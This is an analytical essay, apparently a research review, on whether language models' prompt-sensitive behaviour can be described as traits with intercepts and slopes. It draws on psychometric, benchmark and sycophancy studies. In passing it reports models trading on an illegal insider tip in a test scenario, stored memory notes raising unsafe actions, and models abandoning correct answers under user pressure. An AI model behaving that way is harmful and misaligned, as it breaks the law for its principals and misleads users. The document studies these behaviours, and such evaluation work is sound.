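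Some randomness can remain at a temperature of zero, so the standard deviation across prompts may not come entirely from differences between the prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. The standard deviation across prompts also doesn't separate effects that all language models share from those peculiar to one. If a certain order raised every language model's score by the same amount, each would look unstable even though their reaction norms were parallel.

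Larger language models' answers varied less. They were also more extreme, which Tosato and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be as high as 2 when answers average 3, but no higher than 0.87 when they average 4.8.

Rewording added to the variability that reordering caused in the four language models with more than 50 billion weights, but had no clear effect in the 19 smaller ones. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the large models less variable and the small ones much more variable, with P < 0.001 in both groups. But a signed-rank test on four pairs can't give a two-sided P value below 0.125, so the data points must have been something more numerous than language models, such as questions. With only four large models, all from the Llama and Qwen families, the results are weak evidence about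 large language models in general, though they are good evidence about those four.

Having a language model write out its reasoning before answering mostly increased the variability of its answers, including in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, so the standard deviation includes both the response to question order and random variation, and either could have increased. In most of the open language models, the probability of the chosen answer also rose. Both can happen because reasoning that ends in agreement makes an answer of 4 almost certain, but the reasoning in the next run may end in disagreement.

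Results are more stable when identical prompts are repeated. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They presented each of the 157 items in a separate conversation and ran the whole set five times in Chinese and five times in English. Answers varied much less between repeats of the same language model than between different language models. A classifier identified the language model from its answers in a held-out run about 84 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. When the classifier was trained on answers in one language and tested on answers in the other, its accuracy was at most 73 to 78 percent.

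Each language model had a recognizable set of levels and varied little around them. Switching languages shifted those levels, but the models still differed from one another. This is compatible with the results of Tosato and colleagues, who changed what came before each question.

Shao and colleagues also compared two wordings of the instructions, and GPT-5.4 changed relatively little between them. But they ran one wording in April 2026 and the other in June, so any updates to the language models in between would look like an effect of wording. Their repeated runs may also understate how much answers vary, because the program made up to five attempts to get a valid answer. A language model that refuses a question 80 percent of the time would still give a valid answer within five attempts 67 percent of the time.

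A larger problem with questionnaires is that the answers may not match behavior. *AgentHabit* (September 2026) compares what 14 language models reported about their habits with what they did on everyday tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports and behavior had a similarity score of 0.965 for the use of decorative symbols, but 0.375 for when to ask the user a question. None of the 14 models scored above 0.5 for when to ask a question.

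### Reactivity, compliance and pressure

Jeong's Model Temperament Index, from April 2026, scores language models mostly on their behavior, with separate scores for responses to context (Reactivity) and to demands (Compliance). Reactivity is how much a model's answers change when Jeong rewords a question, moves it to another setting, describes the same outcome as a gain or a loss, or mentions an observer. None of these changes requires different behavior. To measure Compliance, a simulated user disputes the model's opinion for five turns, starting politely and ending by doubting its competence. The Compliance score is the share of topics on which the model reverses its opinion at least once. A separate measure covers obedience to formatting instructions.

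| Language model | Weights (billions) | Reactivity | Opinions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.11 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.22 | 100% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.35 | 70% |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.8 | 0.39 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 0.41 | 30% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 base | 8 | 0.56 | 0% |

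Both columns measure responses. The study has no estimate of scatter because the temperature was zero. The published Reactivity scores equal the scores for changes in answer length, so they measure less than the name suggests. Phi-4-mini's score of 0.44 means the shorter answer in a pair was on average 44 percent shorter than the longer one. Changes in content words were smaller, between 0.03 and 0.16 for the nine language models other than Llama 3.1 base, which hasn't been trained to be an assistant.

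Jeong concludes that Reactivity and Compliance are largely independent. Across nine of the ten language models, the scores in the table have a correlation of −0.37. (The paper prints 0.37, apparently because it reversed the Compliance scale for that figure.) With only nine models, the uncertainty range runs from about −0.83 to 0.39, so a strong relationship remains possible. The reversal rates are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 10 percent, which suggests they are based on ten topics, and five reversals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 percent. All ten models are small and open, so the results may not carry over to the large commercial ones.

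Models that resisted one kind of pressure didn't always resist another. Qwen3 never reversed an opinion but did worst of all the models on questions containing a false premise, while Gemma 2 always reversed its opinion but handled false premises well. Resistance seems to correlate more strongly between similar kinds of pressure. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (January 2026) reports how often 15 language models gave in to one user's authority and how often to a group. The correlation between the two rates was 0.56, so each explains about 31 percent of the variance in the other.

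Jeong had earlier tested directly for an individual-by-environment interaction in *Model Medicine*, published in March 2026, by measuring how often language-model agents survived under different language conditions. Survival differed strongly between language models (P = 0.00005). The language condition had no significant average effect (P = 0.235), but its effect depended on the language model (P = 0.039). This resembles the zebrafish in cloudy water, whose average hardly changed while individuals changed in different directions. The evidence for the interaction is modest, though, and survival rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, which can make parallel reaction norms look non-parallel.

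In *SyPS*, published in August 2026, Huang, Fu and Ren scored level and response separately. They gave nine open language models the same personal dilemmas and doubtful claims under eight prompts. One prompt was neutral, six added a cue such as distress or a wish for reassurance, and one asked for an independent judgment. The level is the share of neutral prompts on which the model sided with the user, and the response score is the share of all pairs of prompts on which its verdicts differed. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made models side with the user more, and the two scores weren't closely related.

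But the response score depends on the level. If a language model sides with the user under s of the eight prompts, its score for that dilemma is s(8 − s)/28, which is 0.57 when s is 4 and 0.25 when s is 7. A language model that nearly always sides with the user must therefore score low. Random verdicts would also raise the score. A language model that ignored the cues and sided with the user at random half the time would average 0.5. Comparing particular cues with the neutral prompt avoids this second problem, because random variation would not consistently favor one direction.

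### How much of a test score depends on the prompt

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made versions of standard test questions with typos, extra spaces or punctuation, irrelevant text or different wording. They then split the variance in correct answers into a part due to the question and a part due to the version of the prompt. Suppose a language model answers one question correctly in all ten versions and another in five of ten. The success rates, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625, which is the question part. The variance within questions is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the prompt part is their average, 0.125. The version of the prompt therefore accounts for two-thirds of the total variance.

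In the October 2026 version of the study, the prompt share was around half for most of the six open language models and over 25 percent for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the open models in 63 percent of cases, so some of the response was specific to individual models.

Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe the prompt share as an upper limit. In the example, the language model might have had a 50 percent chance of answering the second question correctly whatever the wording. Most of the effect came from damaged or padded text. In Claude Opus 4.5, the worst kind of word-level damage lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while the worst rewording lowered it by 0.4 points. GPT-5 was an exception, losing 5.7 points to rewording.

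Messing used a statistical model with more terms, covering questions, prompt wordings, language models, temperatures, most of their pairwise interactions, and repeated runs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance, compared with more than half in *Brittlebench*.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Messing used four complete, undamaged wordings, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent. Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of single answers, while Messing split the variance of an average over 200 questions and several wordings. For example, if question difficulty has a variance of 0.10 in single answers and reactions to the wording of particular questions have a variance of 0.08, the wording share is 44 percent. For the same model, averaging over 200 questions and four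 wordings shrinks the variances to 0.10/200 and 0.08/800, and the wording share falls to 17 percent.

Messing also reanalyzed a test in which 17 language models did computer tasks under six harnesses. A harness is the program that gives a language model its instructions and tools, so Messing treats it as a kind of prompt. The interaction between language model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, which directly estimates the model-by-prompt term on actual tasks. It was large enough that the uncertainty ranges of all 16 pairs of neighbors in the ranking overlapped once Messing included it.

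### Sensitivity that comes from scoring

A prompt can change the form of an answer without changing its content, and a rigid scoring rule may count the new form as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models six tests, using 12 prompt templates. They scored most answers twice, once by the usual rules and once with another language model as the judge.

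On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompt templates under the usual scoring rules, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open language models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a harder science test, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The two scoring methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the usual rules already accepted equivalent answers.

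Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test. For 27 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those from GPQA, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. So some answers do change with the template, although scoring explains much of the apparent sensitivity in overall accuracy. The average can stay stable despite these changes because gains and losses can cancel out.

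A single scoring decision can greatly change the measured effect of prompts. Messing's analysis of MMLU excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many answers to it ran too long, and the program cut them off. Including this wording and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7 to 70 percent.

Ratings can also depend on which model judges the answers. In another of Messing's analyses, three language models judged the safety of 141 answers from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two other models. The choice of judge and its interactions with other factors accounted for 73 percent of the variance in the average rating. The wording of the judges' instructions, averaged over judges, accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

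### Insider trading in different words

Scoring rules matter less when the outcome is a clear action. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (November 2025), Henselmans and Prinzhorn tested language models in a scenario where the model manages a company's investments and receives an illegal tip about a merger. They varied names, punctuation, formatting and sentence structure but kept the dilemma the same. They ran seven models on 36 versions, 300 times each, at a temperature of 0.7.

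GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip in essentially every trial. Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trading differed by 88.7 percentage points between the prompt versions with the highest and lowest rates, and the difference was at least 70 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Aithos' fuller account, reports that when only names changed, Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 43 percent of trials when its company was Meridian Partners and in 88 percent when it was Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 trials per version, the standard error of each rate is under 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

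The test therefore measures both level and response, and language models differed greatly in both. It can't show that the three models that refused are insensitive to wording, because if a model's true violation rate is 0.01 percent, a prompt that triples its odds of a violation will usually still produce none in 300 trials. The test also covers only one dilemma.

A follow-up, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, tested 200 shorter and longer versions of the original scenario, with 100 runs each. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in over 85 percent of runs with the original text and in 1 percent with shorter versions. Claude Haiku 3 traded illegally most often at around the original length and less often with much shorter or much longer prompts, so a straight-line fit would miss the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 never traded illegally. The post suggests that the published scenario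 may have entered the training data of newer language models and caused them to behave badly when given it again. Another possible explanation is that much shorter versions lose some of the pressure to trade illegally.

### Language models from late 2026

*The Memory Trap* (2026), from November, tests what happens when language models keep notes between sessions. In one session a user tells GPT-5.6 to prioritize speed, and GPT-5.6 saves a note about it. The note then becomes part of the prompt in later tasks. These are its rates of unsafe actions in four comparisons:

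| Test set | Without the note | With the note | Increase in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 18% | 30% | 12 | 2.0 |
| Confirmation | 15% | 31% | 16 | 2.5 |
| Self-verification | 35% | 49% | 14 | 1.8 |
| Self-verification | 7% | 29% | 22 | 5.4 |

The response was largest where the level was lowest, on either scale. When GPT-5.6 received transcripts of the earlier sessions instead of its notes, its rates of unsafe action stayed close to those without memory. Without notes, GPT-5.6 acted unsafely more often than the Claude models on several tasks, so the study compares each language model with its own baseline. Comparing only the rates with notes would have confused differences in level with differences in response.

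*AlienBench* (2026), also from November, has language models describe a creature from another planet, and judges score the novelty of the result. Each language model gave ten answers to each of five rewordings. Here are the average scores of two of them:

| Prompt | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 3.20 | 1.06 |
| Rewording A | 6.57 | 5.40 | 1.17 |
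| Rewording B | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0 |
| Rewording C | 4.50 | 5.07 | −0.57 |
| Rewording D | 3.97 | 4.10 | −0.13 |
| Rewording E | 3.93 | 4.13 | −0.20 |

Rewording A, which asks for an "organism" instead of a "creature", raised both models' scores by more than 2 points, so its effect was mostly shared. Rewording C, which adds that the creature evolved on its planet, raised Gemini's score by 1.87 points and Claude's by only 0.24. Claude scored higher than Gemini under the original prompt but lower under three of the five rewordings.

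For these two language models, the effect of wording common to both accounts for about 84 percent of the variance among the 12 averages. Differences in how the models react to wording account for about 14 percent, and the difference in their overall level accounts for under 2 percent. But each average is the mean of only ten answers. If single answers had a standard deviation of about 1.5, chance alone would produce nearly as much apparent difference in the models' reactions.

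## Does a slope clarify what a language model's trait is?

A language model's answers change with its prompt, and some researchers take this to mean that it has no fixed personality. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four language models two personality questionnaires and several rewritten versions of each, and ran every version 100 times. They concluded that a language model's traits depend on its input and are spread over a range of possible answers, whereas a person's are stable.

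### Reasons to use a line

By this reasoning, people might not have traits either. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) summarize research showing that trait-related behavior varies more within a person from moment to moment than between people. In one study of Reddit posts that they cite, 72 to 74 percent of the variation was within people, although this included measurement noise. Psychologists kept the concept of a trait anyway. Whole Trait Theory, for example, defines a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states around a stable level.

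Harry and Feng, who study simulated people, also separate the shared response to a situation from the response specific to one person. This distinction matters for language models too, because a shift that all of them share can leave the differences between them unchanged. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five language models to choose between countries, for instance on which has "better vibes". The models chose either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Compared with its own average, each model leaned toward poorer countries (the "Global South") in the video scripts and toward richer ones when it had no task.

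Some differences between models did change between contexts in another of their experiments, in which nine language models wrote freely and a program scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The average agreement between the models' rankings in different contexts was 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the scores were so close together that small changes were enough to reorder the models.

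A line can also distinguish language models that look identical under a default prompt. In the earlier example, models A and B gave up correct answers equally often until the user began to object.

Finally, describing a trait as a line requires a researcher to state the conditions under which a claim about it holds. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. "Claude values its own design above human life" is therefore too vague to be true or false. Trhlik and colleagues recommend always reporting the task along with the preference. They also found that the prompt without a task was one of the most unusual of the five, so it isn't a natural baseline.

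Some evidence suggests that narrower claims predict behavior better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 language models a questionnaire and then a behavioral task in the same conversation. Answers about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. Answers about the specific behavior correlated with it at 0.40 on average, on tasks that tested risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others. But the questionnaire answers were still in the conversation during the task, so the models may just have been staying consistent with them.

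### Rewording as failed measurement

The most serious objection to treating prompt sensitivity as a trait comes from the theory of psychological testing. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, proposes a "dual-validity framework", which requires researchers to show both that a score means what they think it means and that their experiment supports their causal conclusions. The score must first be reliable. One requirement, called parallel-forms reliability, is that two versions of a test that mean the same thing give the same result.

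Language models often fail to meet this requirement. Lin cites a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. Such a reversal is better read as a flaw in the measurement than as a trait of the model. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical pattern that researchers mistake for a psychological one.

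Unreliability also limits how well a score can predict other things. The correlation between a measure and anything else can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 allows a correlation of at most 0.63.

The size of the problem varies. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 small language models act out five personas. They also varied the answer symbols and the wording of the persona, task instruction and question, without changing the meaning. For a substantial share of questions, these changes explained more of the variation in answers than the personas did. In the larger Llama 3.3, by contrast, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task produced significant differences more often than rewording did, in 37 percent of comparisons versus 10 percent (3 of 30). Changing the temperature did so in 5 percent, about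 what chance alone would produce.

Lin's objection holds even if a language model's reaction to wording is perfectly repeatable. If a language model always prefers the option labeled "(A)", that preference is a real property of the model, but it isn't the moral preference the researcher wanted to measure.

It also isn't always clear which prompts should count as versions of the same test. Lin allows versions to differ in their answer labels and response formats. Messing requires them to share the same answer format, task, inserted material, amount of reasoning and scoring. Under Messing's stricter rule, a researcher could argue that "(A)" and "Case 1" belong to different tests. The researcher has to choose a rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they could call a change "only wording" if its effect is inconvenient or a "condition" if its effect is interesting.

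Even a score that passes every reliability check may measure the wrong thing. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared answers to oppositely worded statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If people differ mainly in how much they worry, those who agree more with the first statement will agree less with the second, but if they differ mainly in how often they choose high numbers whatever the statement, those who agree more with the first will also agree more with the second.

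The correlation between the two kinds of statement was −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people and +0.68 among 56 language models. In the paper's equations, a preference for one end of the scale accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences, where r is this correlation. That share is 9 percent for people and 84 percent for language models. Over five personality traits, it ranged from 9 to 16 percent for people and from 81 to 90 percent for language models. The preference was stable within each language model, so it would produce a repeatable intercept.

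A preference for high numbers could also produce a slope. Suppose a language model rates both "I worry" statements and oppositely worded ones 3 out of 5 in an ordinary conversation and 4 out of 5 when the user is angry. A questionnaire with only "I worry" statements would show worry rising by one point. If the questionnaire includes both kinds, the researcher can score worry as half the difference between the two ratings. That score is zero in both conditions, so only the preference for high numbers has changed. Studies of slopes therefore need oppositely worded items, or options in both orders, at every level of the condition.

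Meyer and colleagues don't conclude that language models have no dispositions. A statement like "I like to go to parties" may be a poor test of a language model's dispositions because a model can't go to parties.

### Description without explanation

Suppose three language models give up correct answers more often as a user keeps objecting, and the slope of that increase is the same for all three. One may treat each objection as evidence that it made a mistake. Another may have learned in training that agreeing earns approval. The third may be continuing a pattern from its training text, where people who face repeated objections usually back down. The slope doesn't show which explanation applies to which model.

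Lin discusses a theory of measurement on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the score. On that theory, a slope can't be considered a valid measure of "deference" until someone has shown that deference exists in the model and causes the slope.

Behavioral ecologists have the same problem and mostly accept it. They say that a fish has a steep slope without claiming to know what happens in its brain, and the slope still helps them predict its behavior. Researchers can use slopes in the same modest way for language models, but giving a slope a name like "insecurity" suggests a cause that nobody has shown.

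A researcher can also narrow down the cause by adding a condition in which the user admits to guessing. The objections then provide little evidence, so the first language model's slope should become much flatter. The second model's slope should change less, since the user still wants agreement.

Another worry is that no behavior could show the framework to be wrong. A reaction norm can be any function, so one will fit whatever a language model does under 20 prompts. If any pattern counts as a "trait", we learn nothing about a model's behavior from hearing that it has one.

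This is true of the general definition but not of a particular line. A line fitted to language model B's conversations with zero, one and two objections predicts that B will give up 86 percent of its correct answers after four. If the real figure is 40 percent, the line is wrong. The vagueness returns if the researcher adds curves, changes the scale or redefines the condition after each failure. To answer the criticism, the researcher therefore has to make predictions in advance.

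### Distributions and activations

Wang and colleagues propose defining a language model's personality as a distribution over many runs, with a mean and a variance that both depend on the prompt. This is close to what a double hierarchical model already describes, though they present it as an alternative to fixed traits.

Their data also show large, lasting differences between language models. On the original version of one questionnaire, the average neuroticism scores were 18.4 for both DeepSeek and GPT-4o, 33.9 for ChatGLM3-6B and 34.5 for Llama 3.1. The variance between these averages is about 83, while the variance over repeated runs of the same model averages 6.3, so repeatability is about 0.93. The gap between the low-scoring pair and the high-scoring pair remained in all three rewritten versions of the questionnaire.

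With only four language models, this mostly reflects a difference between two large ones and two small ones. The small ones also scored near the middle of the scale on nearly every trait, as they would if they ignored the direction of the statements. The data don't support the claim that language models are far less stable than people, because that claim compares a correlation across people with a variance within language models, which are different quantities.

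A stronger version of the distributed account, in which each prompt brings out its own behavior, would conflict with the reaction norm approach. If it were true, a language model's answers to some prompts would reveal nothing distinctive about its answers to others.

A very different account locates traits inside the language model. As it generates text, its network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used these to measure personality. To measure extraversion, they had a language model answer questions under a prompt that encouraged outgoing behavior, one that discouraged it, and a neutral one. They averaged the activations for each prompt and calculated how far the neutral average lay along the direction from "discouraged" to "encouraged". Another language model scored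 the encouraged and discouraged answers from 0 to 100. The final score is

s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋)

where s₋ and s₊ are the average scores of the discouraged and encouraged answers, and c is the neutral prompt's position between them. If the two averages are 10 and 90 and the neutral prompt lies 40 percent of the way along, the language model's extraversion is 42.

They repeated each method with ten sets of rewritten questions. These are the standard deviations across the ten sets, in points out of 100:

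| Language model and trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Scored free answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, extraversion | 10.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, agreeableness | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3, extraversion | 9.8 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3, agreeableness | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The activation scores were steadier than both questionnaires on all five traits, though for agreeableness they were hardly steadier than scored free answers.

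A steady score can still be wrong. The methods gave Qwen extraversion scores of 48, 67, 59 and 43, and they differ on whether Qwen or Llama is more extraverted. The activation method also assumes that neutral behavior lies on a straight line between two kinds of acting, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge may be false. They tested only three small language models, mostly with single questions.

The rewrites also changed only the questions or the encouraging and discouraging instructions. Nobody argued with the language model or gave it a different job, so the study can't show that its internal position stays the same when conditions change. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it does, because it found that activations within a single personality domain could differ as much between situations as between domains. *Don't Ask* (2026) warns that readings of emotion from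 activations may reflect the emotion a language model is expressing in that conversation rather than a state that exists independently of it.

So activations can have a reaction norm too, because a researcher could plot the internal extraversion score against user pressure and find an intercept and a slope. Unlike answers alone, activations also let researchers test causes. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which researchers alter the activations associated with a trait and check whether the language model's advice shifts in a wide range of situations. They also count how many answers remain coherent, because a strong enough alteration can make most answers incoherent, and the few that remain can be misleading.

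### Predicting new prompts

These views make different predictions about prompts that the researcher hasn't used yet. Suppose a researcher gives many language models a large set of prompts, with several wordings at each of several strengths of pressure. She sets some prompts aside and fits four equations to the rest. Each one adds a term to the one before:

1. A shared effect of each prompt: zᵢₚ = μ + wₚ
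2. An intercept for each language model: zᵢₚ = μ + wₚ + aᵢ
3. A slope for each language model: zᵢₚ = μ + wₚ + aᵢ + bᵢxₚ
4. A separate reaction of each language model to each prompt: zᵢₚ = μ + wₚ + aᵢ + bᵢxₚ + dᵢₚ

Here z is a language model's average score over many samples and x is the strength of the pressure. For a prompt she set aside, she can estimate w from the other models' answers, then use each equation to predict the remaining model's score.

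On the original prompts, the last equation always fits best because it has a separate number for every average. On a new prompt, d is unknown and has to be set to zero, so the last equation makes the same prediction as the third. Testing on new prompts therefore addresses the objection that a flexible function fits anything.

The table shows the expected squared errors in three invented populations. In each, the language models' differences from the shared effect have a total variance of 1.7. In the first population, intercepts contribute 1.0, slopes 0.6 and separate reactions 0.1. In the second, intercepts contribute 1.6 and separate reactions 0.1. In the third, intercepts contribute 0.1 and separate reactions 1.6.

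| Prediction | Slopes differ | Mostly intercepts differ | Mostly separate reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, shared effect only | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| New prompts, with intercepts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| New prompts, with slopes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| New prompts, with separate reactions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Old prompts in a later session, with separate reactions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(These figures assume enough data to know each intercept and slope exactly, and reactions that last. With less data, all the errors would be larger, and adding slopes that don't really differ could make predictions slightly worse.)

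If slopes clearly reduce the error on new prompts, as in the first column, a description of a language model's traits should include them. If intercepts do just as well, the trait is a level, and all the language models share the same response to pressure. The result in the third column would support the strong version of the distributed account. Each language model would still be recognizable from its answers to familiar prompts, but those answers would be little help in predicting how it handles an unfamiliar one. If even the separate reactions failed to recur in later sessions, the apparent differences would have been noise.

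A researcher can test the activation account the same way, by measuring each language model's activations under a neutral prompt and adding the result as a predictor. If this predicted behavior under pressure better than the fitted line alone, it would be good evidence that the activations contain information that the answers don't.

The word-rating study, *Machine individuality*, comes closest to this test. On average, a language model's own reactions on other scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance in its reactions on a held-out scale as other language models' reactions did. That counts against the strong distributed account for word ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the reactions persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict behavior outside the rating task.

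The prompts the researcher sets aside should differ from the others in more than one way. New wordings at the same levels of pressure test whether the slope depends on particular sentences. Stronger pressure than any in the first set tests whether the line continues or flattens. New questions test whether a language model that gives in about geography also gives in about medicine.

A fish tested again in its second season has aged and learned, but a language model with the same weights and settings hasn't changed, so running the same prompt a month later only gives another sample. If the company has updated the model in the meantime, the researcher is testing a different individual. A later session would be more informative if other material came before the prompt in the conversation.

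Kocielnik and colleagues similarly compared tasks given after a questionnaire with the same tasks in a fresh conversation. Behavior was almost perfectly reproducible for implicit bias, partly reproducible for honesty and not at all for giving in to others. These correlations were across different settings of the same language model, so they don't show whether the language models kept their ranking. But they suggest a slope for giving in to others, the most natural candidate, may also be among the hardest to reproduce.

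### Pressure, rewording and instructions

Slopes make the most sense for graded conditions such as pressure, conversation length or the user's stated expertise. The researcher can say in advance what one more unit means and test the line's predictions at levels she hasn't tried. If it predicts well, "quickly gives up correct answers as objections increase from zero to four" is a better trait claim than "agreeable". Writing tasks such as essays and video scripts also change the situation meaningfully, but they have no natural order. For those, reporting a separate expected score for each task is simpler and loses no information, as the comparison with character states showed.

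Rewordings of a prompt have no order, so reactions to them have no slope. When the aim is to measure some other trait, these reactions are error, which averaging over many wordings reduces. Suppose lasting differences between language models have a variance of 1 and their reactions to wording have a variance of 1.5. One wording then gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.40, and the average of ten gives 1 / (1 + 0.15), or 0.87. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for high numbers that is the same in every wording. The variance of the reactions is also worth knowing for a company whose customers will phrase the same request in many ways.

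Instructions are a different case because a model's response to them partly measures obedience. But the response depends on more than the instruction. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the same personality description gave different impressions depending on the role and style paired with it.

*EigenBench* (2025), which scores how well language models' behavior fits a written set of values, combined five language models with five personas. It attributes 79 percent of the variance in scores to the persona and 21 percent to the language model. But it counts all the variation within a language model as the persona's effect, even though some of it arises because language models differ in how strongly they respond to the personas.

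For example, suppose one language model scores 8 with a kind persona and 2 with a harsh one, while another scores 6 with both. By the formula, the persona would account for 95 percent of the variance. Half of that is the average effect of the persona, and the other half comes from the first model following its instructions more closely than the second. That difference could be a trait, but the trait would be obedience, not kindness. To show that this obedience is general, a researcher would have to check that the first model also responds more strongly to other instructions, such as to be brief or cautious.
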